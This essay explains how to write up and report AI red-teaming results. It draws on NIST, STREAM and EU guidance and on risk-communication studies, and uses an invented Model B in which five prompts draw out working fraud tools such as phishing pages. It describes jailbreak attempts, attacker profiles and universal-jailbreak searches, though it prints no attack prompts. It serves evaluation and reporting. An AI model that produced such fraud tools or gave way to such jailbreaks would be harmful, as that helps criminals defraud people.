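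### What official guidance asks for

NIST's draft guidance AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, is voluntary. It mainly covers tests of ability, though many of its practices also suit tests of robustness. It recommends that testers quantify uncertainty from two sources, the randomness in the model's outputs and the choice of test questions. NIST's later guidance on statistical models also separates these sources. AI 800-2 sets no minimum number of trials per question and treats the number as a trade-off between cost and precision. It also recommends that testers qualify their claims, and warns that a statistical analysis may not account for factors such as prompt format.

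In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (March 2026), researchers at Princeton University say they want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because a single run cannot show whether a system always fails on the same tasks (like Model B) or fails unpredictably (like Model A). They also want reports to include the worst outcomes and the severity of failures, because an average gives the same weight to a badly formatted answer and a deleted database.

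Their evidence comes from more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary and note that they used few benchmarks.

Their proposal needs adjusting for red teams. They ran each task five times, but a prompt that works on 4% of attempts has only an 18% chance of working at least once in five tries. They also argue that failures on a fixed set of tasks are easier to fix. That is true if the developer finds them first, but until then an attacker can reuse them.

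STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, covers tests of whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under the standard, developers should report the number of test runs and the statistical uncertainty, and explain how each test relates to a threat. They should also state what results would have changed their conclusion, which would answer Mowshowitz's complaint.

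The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to a safety case. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code's safety and security chapter, they send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. They must explain why they consider the risks acceptable, what safety margin they have allowed, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. Their tests must be scientifically rigorous and reproducible, but the code sets no minimum number of attempts, and developers may express a risk in numbers or in words.

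Outsiders have little evidence of how well developers comply with the code, because the full reports go to the AI Office and the public may see only summaries. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025. Anthropic says it hires outside evaluators under its compliance framework, which covers both the code and California's law on frontier AI.

Readers can partly check the public cards against the NIST draft and STREAM. In its Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic gives the number of scenarios and attempts for its main prompt-injection tests and describes the attackers. It omits confidence intervals, although it has the counts needed to calculate them.

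## One finding written up for a decision-maker

In this invented example, Model B gave harmful answers in 40 of 1,000 attempts, all on five of the 100 prompts. Each prompt has a different online fraud goal, such as creating a fake bank page that steals passwords. The developer wants to sell the model to businesses, which will use it in five settings: chat, a coding tool, a web browser, email and direct control of a computer. The red team tested only chat and the coding tool. People checked some of the automated judge's verdicts, and experts spent 40 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one.

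Reducing this finding to "the model resisted 96% of attacks" would falsely reassure a board member that attackers nearly always fail.

Another writer might put "the model can be made to produce dangerous content", which leads readers to believe that anyone who tries will succeed. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, argue that when people can easily picture an event, they may stop distinguishing what is remotely possible from what is probable. The quoted sentence is also true of nearly every model, so it doesn't help the board decide about this one.

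### The statement, line by line

A single page can hold enough information for a decision. The Drug Facts Box gives numbers for a medicine's benefits and harms on one page. According to *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, people given the box in randomised trials understood more and made better-informed choices than people given the standard information. One of the paper's authors helped develop the box.

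> We advise putting Model B on sale for use in chat and the coding tool once a retest shows that the developer has fixed the five prompts described below.

Without this line, the board could mistake advice about two settings for approval of all five. There is also good evidence for organising a text around the reader's decision. In *Public Understanding of Risk and Benefit of Mifepristone*, a randomised trial with 311 women, those who read a text about an abortion drug organised this way had an average comprehension score of 6.34, compared with 5.40 for the US drug regulator's text and 5.50 for the seller's.

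> Attacker: A criminal with an ordinary paid account, jailbreaks copied from public forums, and a script that repeats prompts.

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends stating the tools, skills and resources an attack requires. Without these details, one board member may picture a teenager and another a foreign intelligence service. The recommendation is practitioners' advice, not an experimental result.

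> We sent 100 prompts, each with a different goal, ten times each, and repeated any attempt that timed out. We counted an attempt as a success if it produced a working page or script. People checked all 40 successes and a random 100 of the 960 failures, and always agreed with the automated judge. The judge could still have missed nearly 30 successes.

This line shows readers that the count depends partly on how the attacks were scored. *GreyZone* (2026) points out that a timeout does not show that a model resisted an attack. Counting timeouts as failed attacks would therefore make Model B look safer. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight judges on identical outputs, and in one comparison the choice of judge changed which model looked safer. The figure of nearly 30 misses comes from applying the rule of three to the 100 checked failures. That many misses would raise the measured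 rate from 4% to almost 7%.

> Of 1,000 attempts, 40 (4%) succeeded. Our results are also compatible with rates from about 0.6% to 7.4% for other prompts of the same kind.

A figure of 4% without a range looks exact, and Slovic and colleagues warn that a single figure may inspire "undue confidence". Experiments by van der Bles and colleagues suggest that adding the range reduces trust only slightly. The words "other prompts of the same kind" make clear which of NIST's two quantities the range describes.

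A relative figure such as "half the rate of our last model", which the developer may prefer, can sway readers more than an absolute one. Hembroff, Holmes-Rovner and Wills (2004), in *Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication*, surveyed 952 adults in Michigan about a drug that slightly raised the risk of breast cancer. Respondents' willingness to recommend the drug fell significantly further when the survey gave the added risk in relative rather than absolute terms.

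> The red team reached 5 of the 100 goals within ten attempts per prompt. This result is compatible with a true success rate of about 2 to 11 in 100.

Readers may take the 4% as an attacker's chance of ever succeeding. The seat-belt experiment, which compared the risk of one trip with the risk over 40,000 trips, is the best evidence that they need the second figure.

> All 40 successes came from five prompts, three in chat and two in the coding tool. Each of the five worked in eight of ten attempts, and the other 95 prompts never worked. We do not yet know whether the five work for the same reason.

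Forty successful attempts can sound like 40 separate weaknesses. Even describing them as one weakness or five can influence a reader. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment on why cars fail to start, in which people blamed a set of faults for about 30% more breakdowns when a diagram showed the set as two branches instead of one. The red team should therefore say that it doesn't know the cause, and leave open how to group the attempts until it does.

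> The severity is low. On 1 December 2026, free phishing kits and two public models gave nearly the same help as these answers, which would save a beginner a few hours and give an expert nothing new.

This line keeps the board from treating every success as a disaster, and the word "help" shows that "low" describes the harm, not the chance of success. Experiments on risk wording have not covered severity grades, so the line is based on Anthropic's argument that severity depends on what attackers can already do. It includes a date because the comparison will become outdated.

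> Two experts worked separately for 20 hours each and found no universal jailbreak (a single method that achieves more than 75% of our goals). Another expert might find one.

Kaur argues that an expert who adapts each prompt to the last reply has run one trial, however many prompts that takes. By that count, the red team's 40 hours of prompting were two trials, not the thousands of independent tests the board might take them for. Both trials failed, which is still consistent with up to 78% of similar experts succeeding. The rule of three gives a more encouraging result, that finding a universal jailbreak takes at least 13 hours on average, but this holds only if every hour of work has the same chance of success.

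> We did not test the browser, email and computer-control settings, which are three of the five that customers will use. We asked our testers to look for help with fraud, not for leaks of customers' data.

Readers rarely notice what is missing, and this line has stronger evidence behind it than any other. In the car experiment, some people saw a diagram without three of its main branches. The share of breakdowns they attributed to "all other problems" should have risen from 7.8% to 46.8%, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics did almost as badly. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors but still did not fully correct for the missing branches, so a board of engineers needs this line too.

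The line about instructions matters because testers mostly find what they look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that the type of risk named in the instructions affected the results about as much as the choice of model did.

> We would change our advice and recommend against release if any of the five prompts still works after the fix, or if anyone finds a universal jailbreak. We would raise the severity grade if an answer gave an expert real help.

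A board may treat the advice as permanent if the write-up doesn't include what would change it. ODNI's *ICD 203*, the directive that sets writing standards for US intelligence analysts, asks them to identify, where appropriate, indicators that would change how uncertain a major judgement is.

The page can't replace the full record. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) has 28 reporting criteria, and Kaur's template for clean results has more than 20 fields. Most of the information they call for belongs in an appendix, where the board's technical staff can check it.

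### A clean result

Suppose the developer fixes the five prompts and the red team confirms that they no longer work. The team then writes 100 new prompts of the same kind, makes ten attempts with each, and has no successes. Instead of "no vulnerabilities found", it could write:

> After the fix, none of 100 new prompts worked in ten attempts each, though up to about 3 in 100 similar prompts could still work. Six of the same 100 worked before the fix. We tested only chat and the coding tool, and we have not repeated the experts' 40-hour search on the new version.

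The first sentence puts the limit next to the zero so that the two are quoted together. The limit comes from applying the rule of three to the 100 prompts, not the 1,000 attempts. The survey on smear-test letters showed that a vague warning would not be enough.

The six successes on the old version show that the attacks could find this kind of weakness. Kaur calls such a comparison a positive control and finds that developers almost never report one. Without the old version's results, the clean result would be weak evidence that the fix worked. If only 2% of such prompts had worked before, there would be a 13% chance of all 100 new ones failing even if the developer had changed nothing.

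For a rare but catastrophic harm, the statement needs one more sentence: "A test of this size cannot show that the risk is acceptable." Kaur calculates that a model that fails on one prompt in 10,000 would pass a 520-prompt test 95% of the time. The test's upper limit of 0.57% would be correct, but 57 times the true rate.

Developers already have the numbers for such a statement, but in a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact figures for both the harmful cases and the total.

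### When the reader has thirty seconds

*LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) asked security staff what they need from reports on possible attacks. They wanted a clear conclusion, its urgency and the reasons for it, and complained that many reports only list facts. For Model B, the short version could be:

> We advise releasing Model B in chat and the coding tool once the developer has fixed five prompts. Of the 100 prompts we tried, those five produced working fraud tools eight times in ten. The harm is low because free tools give nearly the same help. We have not tested the browser, email or computer control.

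To get from the full page to this version, the writer should cut in the following order:

1. The check on the judge and the hours of expert work
2. The description of the attacker
3. The 4% rate, together with its range
4. The results that would change the advice

The short version for Model B can omit the rate because the count of bad prompts is more useful. Model A has no such group of prompts, so its short version would need the 4% rate and the 34% chance of success within ten attempts. Any rate that is included should be given with its range.

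A shortened write-up should always keep the advice with the settings it covers, the counts with their totals, the severity, and the list of what the team did not test. Without the severity, "working fraud tools eight times in ten" would alarm the board needlessly. Without the list of what was not tested, the board could approve the email assistant based on a test of chat. If the team found no failures, the write-up must also keep the number of prompts and the upper limit on the failure rate.

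The board should have the list of untested settings in front of it when it votes, even if members saw it earlier. Hernandez, Costa Filho and colleagues (2023), in *The benefits of deciding now and not later*, had people learn about a product and then choose from incomplete descriptions, either at once or a week later. Those who waited noticed fewer gaps and felt more confident. The participants were consumers, but a board that gets its briefing a week before the vote could easily make the same mistake.

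### Where the four views would still disagree

A statistician would object to the thirty-second version because it gives "five out of 100" without a range. Adding "about 2 to 11 in 100" takes only a few more words, and a regulator who has set a limit of 5% would need the range.

A forecaster would say more about new prompts, since repeating the old ones adds so little. If 5% of prompts of this kind are bad, an attacker who writes 20 has a 64% chance of writing at least one bad one. Given the range of 2% to 11%, that chance could be from about 30% to 90%. The forecaster would put this chance first and add an estimate of how many such prompts the model will receive in a month.

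Security testers would begin with "Yes, attackers can break it," and would probably leave out the 4%. They would also want to know how much effort an attack takes. The red team could report that finding the first bad prompt took little effort, but could say only that a universal jailbreak takes more than 40 hours of work.

Someone who judges the finding by severity would make "Low" the first word, and would consider the success rate mainly if it changed what an attacker gains. They might allow the release before the fix, since free tools offer nearly the same help. A security tester would be more likely to insist on the fix first, because the same five disguises might also work for more dangerous requests that the red team never tried.
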